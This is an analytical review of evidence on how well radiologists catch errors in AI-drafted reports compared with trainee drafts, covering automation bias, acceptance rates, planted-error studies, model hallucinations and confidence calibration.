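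Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study that tested this with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% when the AI wrongly suggested no cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cancers less often and more briefly, so the AI appears to have affected their search as well as their judgement.

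In the English screening data, by contrast, second readers who could see that a colleague had cleared a woman were just as likely to recommend recalling her as those who could not. The two results are not directly comparable, because the English figure covers every woman whom the first reader cleared, nearly all of them healthy, whereas the AI study singled out missed cancers. A colleague's mistaken all-clear might be just as persuasive as an AI's if it were tested the same way.

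### What happens as radiologists get used to the AI

Experiments lasting 15 minutes, or even four months, cannot show how attendings will behave after years with the same software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an FDA-approved AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% when it did not.

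Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have treated the AI like a new trainee, checking closely at first and relaxing as it proved reliable. Growing automation bias could also explain the drop, and agreement rates alone cannot separate the two. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the study, which could have left less time to dispute the AI's findings. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, although mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists are catching the AI's errors.

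Radiologists also varied greatly, with some rejecting half of the clots that the AI flagged and others accepting nearly all of them. Gaube's participants were similarly divided between those who rejected all the wrong advice and those who rejected none. Attendings also differ widely in how readily they correct trainees, so the precedent seems to hold in this respect. Nobody has shown that the attendings who are strict with trainees are also strict with AI.

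### An expert's short opinion and a trainee's report

The experiments that vary the source of advice compare AI with a senior colleague, whereas an attending reviewing a preliminary report knows that a trainee wrote it. Dr. Johnson was an experienced radiologist with an expert's record. Two thirds of the radiologists in Gaube's 2021 study were aged 25 to 34, and the researchers had invited trainees as well as senior staff, so some participants were trainees receiving advice from a senior doctor, which is the reverse of an overread.

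This probably makes the second premise less plausible. If attendings discount a trainee's opinion more than an expert's, and radiologists follow AI about as readily as an expert, then attendings will follow AI more readily than they follow a trainee. The first assumption is likely but unproven. The second depends on the participants having read that the AI performed as well as experts, and a hospital might make weaker claims about its drafting software.

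The advice was also much shorter than a report. Gaube's participants judged one main diagnosis per case, whereas a draft report on an abdominal CT may contain dozens of statements about different organs, which makes omissions harder to notice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the way a language model presented its advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in radiology cases. A fluent full report might be more persuasive than a one-line diagnosis, or its length might give the attending more chances to spot an error.

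A better experiment would give attendings complete draft reports to correct and sign in their usual software. Real trainees would write half of the drafts and a real AI system the other half. Researchers would then present half of each group as a trainee's work and half as an AI's. If attendings caught fewer errors in drafts presented as AI work, regardless of who wrote them, the difference would be due to their attitude to AI. If they caught fewer in drafts that AI had written, regardless of how the drafts were presented, the difference would be due to the text or the kinds of errors it contained.

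An independent panel would first need to identify the errors in every draft. The researchers would then count how many of those errors the attendings corrected and how many correct statements they changed to incorrect ones, and measure how long they took. Another group would read the same images without a draft, to show whether either kind of draft helped. Errors would have to be uncommon, because a reviewer who finds a mistake in every third draft will soon stop trusting any of them.

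That last requirement means the experiment must be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 67% to 57%, the researchers would need about 370 drafts with a major error under each description. If 5% of drafts contain one and each attending reviews 100 drafts, all described in the same way, that would take about 150 attendings and 15,000 readings. The researchers would need more if attendings differ as much as Gaube's participants did, and still more to compare kinds of error.

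## What happens when radiologists review AI drafts

Studies of full AI drafts have been much simpler than that experiment. In most, researchers time the radiologists and then ask other radiologists to rate the signed reports. Very few studies list the errors in each draft, so the rest can't show what share of the errors the reviewer caught.

### Northwestern's signed reports

The most detailed figures from ordinary hospital work come from Northwestern. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported with an AI draft to 11,980 matched X-rays that the same radiologists had reported before they had drafts. The average time from opening the scan to finishing the report fell from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, a saving of 29.4 seconds, with a margin of error that runs from about 8 seconds to 51. Radiologists who did not use drafts took about as long as before, so a general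 speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the saving.

Tests outside routine care have produced larger time savings. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company reports a 49% saving from a pilot study. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists' own estimates of the time they spent on a CT scan fell from 26 minutes to 13. But drafts do not speed up every radiologist. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, one of three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster with drafts, another 11% faster and the third 9% slower. The third may have checked the drafts more carefully or had trouble with the software.

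To check whether saving time had made the reports worse, Huang's team had radiologists review 800 of the Northwestern reports, half of them written with AI drafts. The reviewers did not know which were which. They read the images themselves, then rated each report from 1 (disagree with most of it) to 4 (all findings appropriately reported). Neither clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) nor writing quality (p = 0.06) differed significantly between the two groups. Reports written with drafts did not have significantly more omissions either.

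Four hundred reports in each group is a small sample for finding rare but serious errors. If 3% of reports written without drafts contain a critical error, the rate with drafts would have to exceed 7% for a simple comparison of two groups this size to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers also agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports, and that much disagreement tends to hide small differences.

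Huang and colleagues also counted the corrections that radiologists added after signing reports, and found 16 without drafts and 17 with them. These numbers are so small that the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them. The counts also exclude errors that nobody noticed.

The closest trainee equivalent to this peer review is the UK audit of emergency abdominal CT, in which major errors were about as common in consultants' addenda as in their own provisional reports. In both the peer review and the audit, radiologists who started from someone else's draft produced reports about as good as those written from scratch.

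Even so, the radiologists may have corrected little. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists rated unedited drafts from an AI model, MAIRA-X, alongside the original reports. They found at least one faulty sentence in 12.3% of the drafts and 11.0% of the originals. If Northwestern's drafts had been that good, signing every one unread would have barely hurt a radiologist's peer review results.

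Northwestern's drafts were probably worse than that, at least for some findings. Huang and colleagues identified 33 X-rays on which radiologists had alerted the treating team to an unexpected pneumothorax. Their system had failed to flag nine of these, and in eight the radiologist had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain while the AI draft reported no significant one. These cases may not show radiologists catching errors in the drafts, because only a limited group of radiologists could use the drafts at the time, and most of the 33 X-rays may have been read by someone who never saw the draft.

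### How much of the text radiologists change

Huang and colleagues measured editing by counting the words that radiologists substituted, added or deleted and dividing by the number of words in the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays, so radiologists made 31 word changes to a typical 100-word chest draft before signing it.

This measures how much radiologists rewrote the drafts, which is a poor guide to how much they corrected. Deleting "no" from "no pneumothorax" counts as one change and could save a life, while a radiologist who prefers a different sentence order might make 40 changes without altering the meaning. Personal style probably explains much of the editing at Northwestern. According to the study's supplement, Huang and colleagues had the model write every chest draft in the format of one standard radiologist, but the radiologists had each built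 their own report templates.

The studies of trainees' overnight work give no equivalent figure because researchers such as Dean and colleagues counted disagreements, not rewritten words. We therefore cannot say whether attendings rewrite AI drafts more heavily than they rewrite trainees' reports.

### When radiologists accept more drafts unedited

A simpler measure is the share of drafts that radiologists accept unedited. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a 2025 study led by Eun Kyoung Hong, who has warned about colleagues "just accepting" mediocre drafts. Five radiologists read 756 public chest X-rays with drafts from KARA-CXR, a research model. They accepted 54.6% of drafts unedited at the start and 60.2% by the end, and the average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3. They accepted 68.9% of drafts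 for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones.

The same software wrote all the drafts, so they presumably did not improve, and the radiologists' habits must have changed instead. They may have got used to the model's phrasing and stopped making unnecessary edits, or they may have become less likely to notice or correct real mistakes.

To find out whether the radiologists had good reason to trust the drafts more, someone would have to check the ones that a radiologist would have edited at the start but accepted by the end, about 6 in every 100. If all six were correct, the added trust was justified. If two of the six contained an error, the signed reports now contained two more errors per hundred.

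If the whole saving of 6.5 seconds per X-ray came from making fewer edits, each avoided edit would have had to take nearly two minutes (6.5 ÷ 0.056 = 116 seconds). That is hard to believe, because the average X-ray took less than half a minute. The radiologists must also have become faster at the rest of the job. They could have been getting used to an unfamiliar program, or they could have been spending less time looking at the images.

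Hong's team write that radiologists' growing comfort "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports", which is a weaker claim than a finding that accuracy held up. The gap between normal and abnormal X-rays shows that radiologists were still reading the drafts with some care. It is less reassuring about the most dangerous drafts, which call an abnormal chest normal, because they resemble the drafts that radiologists accept most readily.

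Taken alone, the rise in acceptance could equally reflect justified trust or weaker checking. It also matches the fall in rejected blood clots that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found over a much longer period, and GE HealthCare's description of attendings who scrutinize some residents' reports less than others. The trainee precedent therefore predicts behaviour fairly well here.

Acceptance rates of 55% or 60% are not directly comparable with results from the large American trainee series, in which attendings recorded no discrepancy for about 96% of reports. Rewording does not count as a discrepancy, so attendings may have edited many of those reports too. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarizes a large chest X-ray study that offers a better comparison. Readers in that study accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3%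 of radiologists' reports, so radiologists apparently object to something in about a quarter of each other's finished reports.

### Looking at the image, and editing a good draft badly

Eye tracking should show whether radiologists save time by looking less at the image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, recorded the eye movements of six trainees and two medical students at a hospital in Aachen. Each read 35 chest X-rays three times, at least two weeks apart. They wrote one set of reports in their own words, one on a template with a menu for each finding, and one on the same template after an AI model had filled it in.

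| | Own words | Blank template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Eye movements across the image | 205 | 123 | 97 |
| Agreement with a panel of six experts (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Most of the drop in eye movements came with the template itself. The further drop when the AI filled it in was not statistically significant, and neither was the change in how long readers' eyes rested on the image. The study found no strong evidence that readers stopped looking at the image, but with eight readers it could easily have missed a moderate decrease.

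For comparison with the last row of the table, the AI's unedited answers had a kappa of 0.81. The readers did better with the AI's help than without it, but on balance their edits moved the reports further from the experts' opinion. In the UK audit, by contrast, consultants corrected far more errors than they introduced, so their review clearly improved the provisional reports.

Khoobi and colleagues see the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the draft. That seems fair, since the researchers had told the readers that the model was unfinished and might make mistakes, and six readers reported low trust in it, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. But critical engagement made these reports worse. The readers were also still learning, and the model was trained on the same department's X-rays and reports, which must have helped it match local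 grading habits. Many of the harmful edits may only have changed "mild" to "moderate".

An inexperienced reviewer can make a good draft worse overall, which complicates the argument from precedent. Few hospitals would let a medical student overrule an attending's report, but a hospital where trainees edit AI drafts could do something similar without realizing it if the software is better than the trainee at the task.

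### Aidoc's peer review

The most favourable results for signed reports come from Aidoc, which announced them on 30 November 2026. According to the announcement, as relayed by Imaging Technology News, independent subspecialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which had started from a draft by the company's First Read software. They scored each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER.

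| | With a draft | Without a draft |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: clinically significant discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: clinically significant discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |

If these differences are due to the drafts, they are large enough to matter to many patients. Aidoc calls the study preliminary and has released it only as a company announcement, which does not explain why some scans were read with a draft and others without. If radiologists could choose, they may have used drafts more often for straightforward scans, or those who used drafts most may already have been better radiologists. Blinding the reviewers would not correct for either.

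Weinberg and colleagues found major discrepancies in 2.4% of trainees' CT reports, which is also Aidoc's figure for CT reports written with a draft. The match is a coincidence. Weinberg's figure counts disagreements that attendings found when they reviewed trainees' work, whereas Aidoc's counts disagreements that remained after a radiologist had reviewed the draft and signed the report.

The scoring also differs. In Aidoc's figures, agreement and significant discrepancies together account for about 99% of reports, which leaves only about 1% for minor disagreements. Attendings in the American series of 141,381 on-call readings recorded three minor discrepancies for every major one. Aidoc's reviewers must have overlooked small differences or graded them more severely.

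The results also don't show that radiologists caught First Read's errors. If every discrepancy counts as an error, Aidoc's rate for unaided CT reading means that a radiologist working alone leaves 44 errors in 1,000 reports. Two hypothetical sets of drafts would each reduce this to 24.

| Errors per 1,000 CT reports | Accurate drafts, weak review | Poor drafts, strong review |
|---|---|---|
| In the drafts | 30 | 120 |
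| Caught by the radiologist | 6 (20%) | 96 (80%) |
| Left in signed reports | 24 | 24 |

In the left-hand column, the radiologist misses four out of five of the draft's errors, yet patients are still much better off than with no draft. Signing every draft unread would leave 30 errors, which is also fewer than the radiologist leaves when working alone. A hospital might reasonably be content with the left-hand column's result, but it could not then claim that the radiologist's review was the main reason its reports were safe, and it would be in trouble if an update made the drafts worse.

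Drafts can also help by mentioning findings the radiologist would have overlooked, and this benefit doesn't depend on the radiologist catching errors in the draft. Harrison.ai reports that in its internal tests, its drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed, averaged over 14 types of urgent finding. A radiologist may delete a correct finding, so 63% is the most the drafts could have added in those tests.

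### Drafts with known errors

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by planting errors in a draft and seeing which ones remain after review. *RadMatch* (2026) comes close to this, although its purpose was to build a benchmark for software that evaluates reports. Four qualified radiologists marked the errors in reports that contained up to seven planted ones.

The radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If these groups averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 6 planted errors, the radiologists found roughly 87%, 77% and 70% of them. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, so probably few of the errors they logged in the other reports were false alarms.

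These percentages are better treated as a ceiling than as an estimate of everyday performance, because the radiologists had been asked to find errors and had no report to sign. A radiologist working through a long list of scans, most of them with good drafts, would probably catch fewer errors. The working estimate for attendings reviewing trainee reports is about two thirds of major errors, just below this range. The catch rate for AI drafts in ordinary use could well be just below it too, but no study has measured that rate.

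In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees edited drafts of chest CT reports. GPT-4 had written the drafts from the findings in the original reports and added one to three deliberate errors to half of them. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed versions. Reports averaged 0.27 such errors when they started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the usual template, which describes a normal scan. The difference could easily be due to chance.

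The published averages allow only a rough estimate of the catch rate. The 30 reports that started from a draft contained about 8 significant errors after signing. About 15 of these drafts had planted errors, between 15 and 45 in all. If all 8 remaining errors were planted, the readers caught between 47% and 82% of the planted errors. The true rate could fall outside this range, because some of the 8 may have been the readers' own mistakes, and some planted errors may have survived but been too minor to count.

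The pilot also tested the drafts under favorable conditions. Apart from the planted errors, they contained the findings of the radiologist who had originally reported the scan, so the readers were mostly checking another doctor's work. Acosta and colleagues acknowledge that simulated drafts may differ from real ones.

Several of the same researchers later used real AI drafts in *First Evaluation of AI-Assisted Preliminary Report Drafting in Abdomen–Pelvis CT* (Rajpurkar, Jindal and colleagues). Seven radiologists each read 50 scans, switching every five cases between AI drafts and ordinary reporting. When the other readers found an urgent condition, radiologists reported it 86% of the time with a draft and 63% of the time without one.

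The study checked reports against the other readers, some of whom had seen the same AI draft. If the software wrongly reported an inflamed appendix and several radiologists left it in, the study would have counted their shared mistake as agreement. The result suggests that radiologists keep much of a draft, but it does not show how well they correct it. They were also more confident with drafts and found the work less demanding, but neither finding is evidence of careful checking. Both studies have commercial ties, since Pranav Rajpurkar co-founded a2z Radiology AI and several of the pilot's co-authors work there part-time.

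Radiologists' own accounts are not a reliable measure of how well they check. Those who tested the *NV-Reason-CT* drafts said the AI had not identified any relevant finding they had missed, and attributed this to their own careful first look at each scan. They may have been right, but they would not have been aware of a nodule they had overlooked.

### AI drafts and trainee drafts side by side

Researchers have mostly asked different questions about the two kinds of drafter. A dash in the table means that these studies give no figure.

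| What researchers measured | Trainee drafts | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a major discrepancy at review | Roughly 1% to 3% in the large American series | – |
| Words changed before signing | – | Median of 31 per 100 for chest X-rays and 63 for others (Huang and colleagues) |
| Drafts accepted without any edit | – | 55%, rising to 60% (Hong's study) |
| Share of major errors caught | About two thirds, probably an overestimate (UK audit, which included other first readers) | – |
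| Significant errors in signed reports, compared with radiologists' own work | 2.9% against 3.1% (UK audit) | 2.4% against 4.4% on CT (Aidoc); no significant difference in ratings (Huang and colleagues) |

Only the last row has entries on both sides, and those differ in scans, scoring and reviewers. The gap in the first row should be easy to fill. A hospital that uses AI drafts already has the drafts and signed reports on file, as Nottingham did for its trainees, and could have someone sort the edits into rewording, minor corrections and major corrections.

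A few studies test AI and junior doctors together. The most realistic is *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, which covered 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray independently, one by editing an AI draft and the other from scratch. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalized the reports.

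Experts gave the juniors' reports an average quality score of 4.36 with the AI draft and 4.12 without it, and the drafts cut the average reporting time from 148 seconds to 121. Scores also varied less with drafts (a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.80), perhaps because the drafts mainly prevented very poor reports. At least three of the experts preferred the unedited AI draft to the unaided junior's report in only 30.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% once a junior had edited the draft.

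This AI alone was usually no better than a junior radiologist, but juniors usually did better with the AI than without it. In Aachen, the AI alone did better than the people editing its drafts. Whether editing improves a draft evidently depends on whether the editor or the AI is better at the task. The Aachen template suited software because it had only a few findings to grade.

In the Chinese study, senior radiologists reviewed reports with and without AI involvement, on the same patients and in their normal work. The main outcomes covered the juniors' reports rather than the seniors' corrections. If the researchers had counted those corrections, they could have shown whether the seniors treated the two kinds of report differently, which is the comparison needed to support the argument from precedent.

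*Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* compares trainees with ChatGPT-4o on a narrower task, writing the short conclusion at the end of a report. Reviewers criticized the accuracy of 3 of 100 conclusions from each. This is weak evidence about the errors a reviewer most needs to catch, because the numbers are tiny and writing a good conclusion does not require finding anything on an image.

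The best evidence on catching errors comes from breast screening, where the "draft" is only a decision on whether to recall the woman. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either AI or a human reader gave the first opinion, and a second reader then gave theirs. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI than if it came from a human. This is evidence against the concern that people defer to machines more than to colleagues.

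Yet the final decisions were less accurate when AI went first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised too many false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen. Second readers can correct a larger share of the AI's mistakes and still leave more uncorrected. For example, if they correct half of a human's mistakes, doubling the odds of correction means they correct two thirds of the AI's. A human who makes 100 mistakes is then left with 50 uncorrected, while an AI that makes 200 is left with 67. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

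The human first readers in that study were not trainees drafting reports, and the set of mammograms contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. The result also doesn't explain why the second readers overturned more of the AI's mistakes. They may have trusted the AI less than they would a colleague, or its mistakes may have been easier to see.

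## How AI drafters differ from trainee drafters

The second readers in the breast screening study may have overturned more of the AI's mistakes because those mistakes were easier to see. That would support the third premise of the argument from precedent, that AI drafts contain errors of a kind that attending review can catch. Testing the premise means comparing the errors in AI and trainee drafts and asking what helps the reviewer decide where to look.

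### What trainees get wrong

*What Do Residents Miss-On Call?* (Alwan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,529 on-call reports with discrepancies at a trauma centre in Houston. Trainees had missed fractures in 32% of them, other injuries in 30%, acute medical findings in 34% and tumours in 8%. These percentages would presumably differ at a hospital with fewer accident victims.

Yang, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretation discrepancies of abdominal imaging by on-call radiology residents*, counted the dangerous findings that trainees got right as well as those they got wrong. Trainees missed active bleeding in 14 patients, more than any other dangerous finding, but that was only 6% of the 222 patients who had it. They misread 10 of 52 bowel obstructions (19%), usually by mistaking a blocked bowel for one that had stopped moving. In 23 of the 30 patients with an important discrepancy,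 the trainee failed to see something on the images.

*Missed or misinterpreted neuroradiologic findings by trainees at an academic medical center* (Wolman, 2015) lists misplaced medical devices and new or growing masses among the critical findings that trainees most often missed on brain and spine scans.

Trainees also make mistakes in writing. Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, tracked every word that attendings added to or deleted from 78,625 trainee reports in Basel. The words attendings changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". In German the last two are "eine" and "keine", so a dictation software error can turn "no fracture" into "a fracture". Departments that used structured templates had fewer edits overall but just as many to these four words.

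The Basel attendings changed about 0.5 words per 100 in trainees' X-ray reports, compared with a median of 31 per 100 in Northwestern's AI drafts of chest X-ray reports. The true gap must be smaller, because the Basel trainees had already discussed each case with an attending and corrected their text, and the Basel count excluded common words such as "the".

Attendings make many of their changes for clarity. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, had GPT-4o compare 5,000 trainee drafts of breast imaging reports with the attendings' final versions. The most common problems were unclear descriptions (35%), inconsistent terminology (32%) and omitted key findings (28%). These percentages are rough, because GPT-4o estimated them from its own summaries of the pairs.

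These researchers all looked for trainee errors in the changes attendings made. Only Yang and colleagues also checked trainees' readings against records of the patients' later treatment, so the others left out errors that attendings missed. Researchers usually find AI errors by having radiologists examine the unedited draft, which should reveal more of them. The lists are therefore better for comparing kinds of error than for comparing error rates.

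### What AI drafts get wrong

Omissions are common in AI drafts too. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* reports that, in the blinded review of MAIRA-X, radiologists found a missing statement in 12.7% of AI drafts and 8.0% of the original reports. After three senior radiologists settled the disputed cases, 3.1% of the drafts and 1.2% of the originals contained a critical error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarizes a large chest X-ray study in which the difference in omissions was smaller. Readers judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed findings, and that 11.3% and 9.7% included false findings.

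AI drafts can also contain statements that a trainee would be unlikely to write. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) tested five models on chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul. It defined a hallucination as anything in a draft that a single frontal X-ray could not show, such as a lateral view or the patient's medical history. One draft mentioned a conversation with a physician that never happened. Four of the models had hallucinations in 5.4% to 17.4% of ratings, but the fifth, AIRead, had them in 0.3%.

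Some of these hallucinations were comparisons with earlier scans, although Lim and colleagues had not given the models any. A system that receives earlier scans, as Northwestern's does, should be less prone to this mistake. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a small test of a research model, which also made unsupported comparisons in 8 of 22 cases and gave a wrong location or side in 3. Omission was again the most frequent problem, with major findings missing in 15 cases.

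Models differ so much that "AI drafts" is almost too broad a category. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports that Hong's research found hallucination rates from 5% to 55%. In the Seoul study, reviewers gave the worst RADPEER score, 3b, in 13.9% of ratings for the original reports, 43.0% for the weakest model and 5.3% for AIRead. AIRead also did better than the original reports on the X-rays that mainly trainees had read (5.6% against 13.3%).

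At least one of the researchers works for AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai. The original reports were also very short, with a median of five words, so the radiologist may have seen some of the "missed" findings and thought them not worth mentioning. For example, the reports mentioned an enlarged heart in only 16 of the 75 patients who had one on CT.

Most errors in AI drafts are therefore of kinds that attendings already meet in trainee reports, so the third premise is partly right. This offers limited reassurance, because attendings often miss omissions, the most common kind. An invented comparison should be easy to catch if the patient has no earlier scan. If there is one, the radiologist has to open it to check whether "unchanged" is true. A wrong side is easy to miss, whether a trainee or an AI wrote it, because the rest of the sentence is correct.

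Reviewers may notice omissions about as often as other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. But a radiologist checking a draft report has to find the missing item on an image.

### What the reviewer knows about the drafter

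An attending may know that one trainee rarely checks the edges of an image and that another diagnoses pneumonia too readily. GE HealthCare describes attendings who adjust their scrutiny to a resident's record, which suggests that they use such knowledge. They would learn little from the year of training alone. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the discrepancy rate was 5.3% for first-years and 8.3% for second-years, perhaps because senior trainees had helped with 77 of the first-years' 187 cases.

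An attending can also ask how sure the trainee is. The nearest AI equivalent is a confidence score, which can be badly wrong. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) describes a model that, working alone, gave every wrong answer a confidence score of 10 out of 10.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, tried to fix this in a small version of MedGemma, an open model from Google. Before training, the confidence it stated in its chest X-ray reports differed from their measured quality by an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained it with this reward:

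reward = λ × [s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)].

Here p is the stated confidence, s is a quality score based on the radiologist's original report, and λ is a scaling constant. For any s, the reward is highest when p equals s, so overstating confidence lowers it. Training reduced the average gap to 0.11.

A score for each sentence would be more useful to a reviewer, but these scores worked less well. The original reports supported only 42% of the model's sentences. If a radiologist had checked only the sentences that scored below 6 out of 10, which made up 27% of the text, that would have covered about a third of the unsupported sentences, by my calculation from the published figures. This is little better than picking sentences at random. Sentence scores also cannot reveal a finding that the draft omits.

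Three raters judged 50 of the reports. The trained model's overall scores matched their opinions better than the untrained model's did, though only modestly. The study did not test whether the scores helped anyone catch errors.

Some systems mark the part of the image that led to a finding, much as a trainee might point to it, but the evidence that such explanations help is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of AI explanations, which improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In Pesapane's study, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, although practice may have contributed. But in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

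Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that marks on the image also did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy in Gaube's 2023 study. All the advice in that study was correct, so the study could not show whether marks help radiologists notice mistakes. Marks may help with only some mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions but not the reasoning that led from the lesions to a cancer stage.

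Written reasoning has had better results, but it has not clearly made radiologists better at rejecting an AI's mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, but followed about 30% of its wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed a similar share (25% to 31%), while those who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed the top one 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong.

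### Hesitant and fluent wording

A trainee who writes "possible small bleed, please review" tells the attending where to look. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) describes such hedging as deliberate, but adds that radiologists vary widely in how they interpret it. The large discrepancy studies compared trainees by year and type of scan, not by how much they hedged, so they cannot show whether attendings check hedged reports more closely.

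Even if attendings do treat a trainee's hedges as warnings, a hedge can only point to something the trainee noticed. A trainee who overlooks a bleed will write "no bleeding" without hedging. Losing this cue in AI drafts should therefore matter more for misinterpretations than for omissions, and omissions make up most of the important trainee errors.

Fluent writing is a poor guide to accuracy in AI drafts. In the Seoul study, reviewers rated the language of one model, Lingshu, as clear 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the original reports. Yet Lingshu received the worst RADPEER score in 43.0% of ratings. MedGemma's long lists of possibilities were the hardest to read, but its drafts had far fewer serious errors than Lingshu's.

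It is less certain whether fluency misleads radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A study led by Jiyoung Song, published in August 2026, comes close to testing it. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. When a suggestion was wrong, a better rationale raised the odds that readers would accept it (odds ratio 1.71), according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong tumour diagnosis after reading a persuasive argument for it. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

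A good rationale differs from a bad one in content as well as style, so Song's result does not isolate the effect of wording. A direct test would show attendings the same false statement in hesitant and in confident language.

Citations seem to have a similar effect outside radiology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been wrong on their own adopted correct AI advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But those who had been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation and only 35% of the time with one.

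AI drafts can also contain hedges. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model whose output includes alternative diagnoses and statements of uncertainty, which radiologists liked. These hedges could replace a trainee's hesitation only if they appeared where the draft is likely to be wrong. MedGemma's weak sentence scores suggest this is difficult, at least for small models.

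### Mistakes that repeat

A trainee who learns in the morning that they missed a bowel obstruction will probably look harder for the next one. After a few years the trainee graduates, and the department trains someone new. A drafting model usually stays the same until its developer updates it, however often radiologists correct its drafts. The corrections may not reach the developer. GE HealthCare cites interviews with 16 American and European radiologists, which found that hospitals mostly monitor AI by manually comparing its output with final reports.

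If a model misses 10% of nodules near the collarbone and hospitals use it on a million patients, it will miss a great many nodules, but no more than a thousand trainees who each missed 10% would miss on the same patients. Trainees have different weaknesses, however, so one might catch a nodule that another would miss. A model's weakness affects the same kind of patient at every hospital that uses it. An update could fix that weakness, or introduce a new one, at all those hospitals at once.

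An advantage of repeated errors is that radiologists can be told to look for them. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* found that an AI tool's false alarms on chest X-rays had common causes, including nipple shadows, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on. It cites research by Bernstein and colleagues suggesting that radiologists are less swayed by AI errors if they have learned to expect them. MAIRA-X is weak at recognizing misplaced tubes and catheters, so its developers tell radiologists to check the position of every one on the image.

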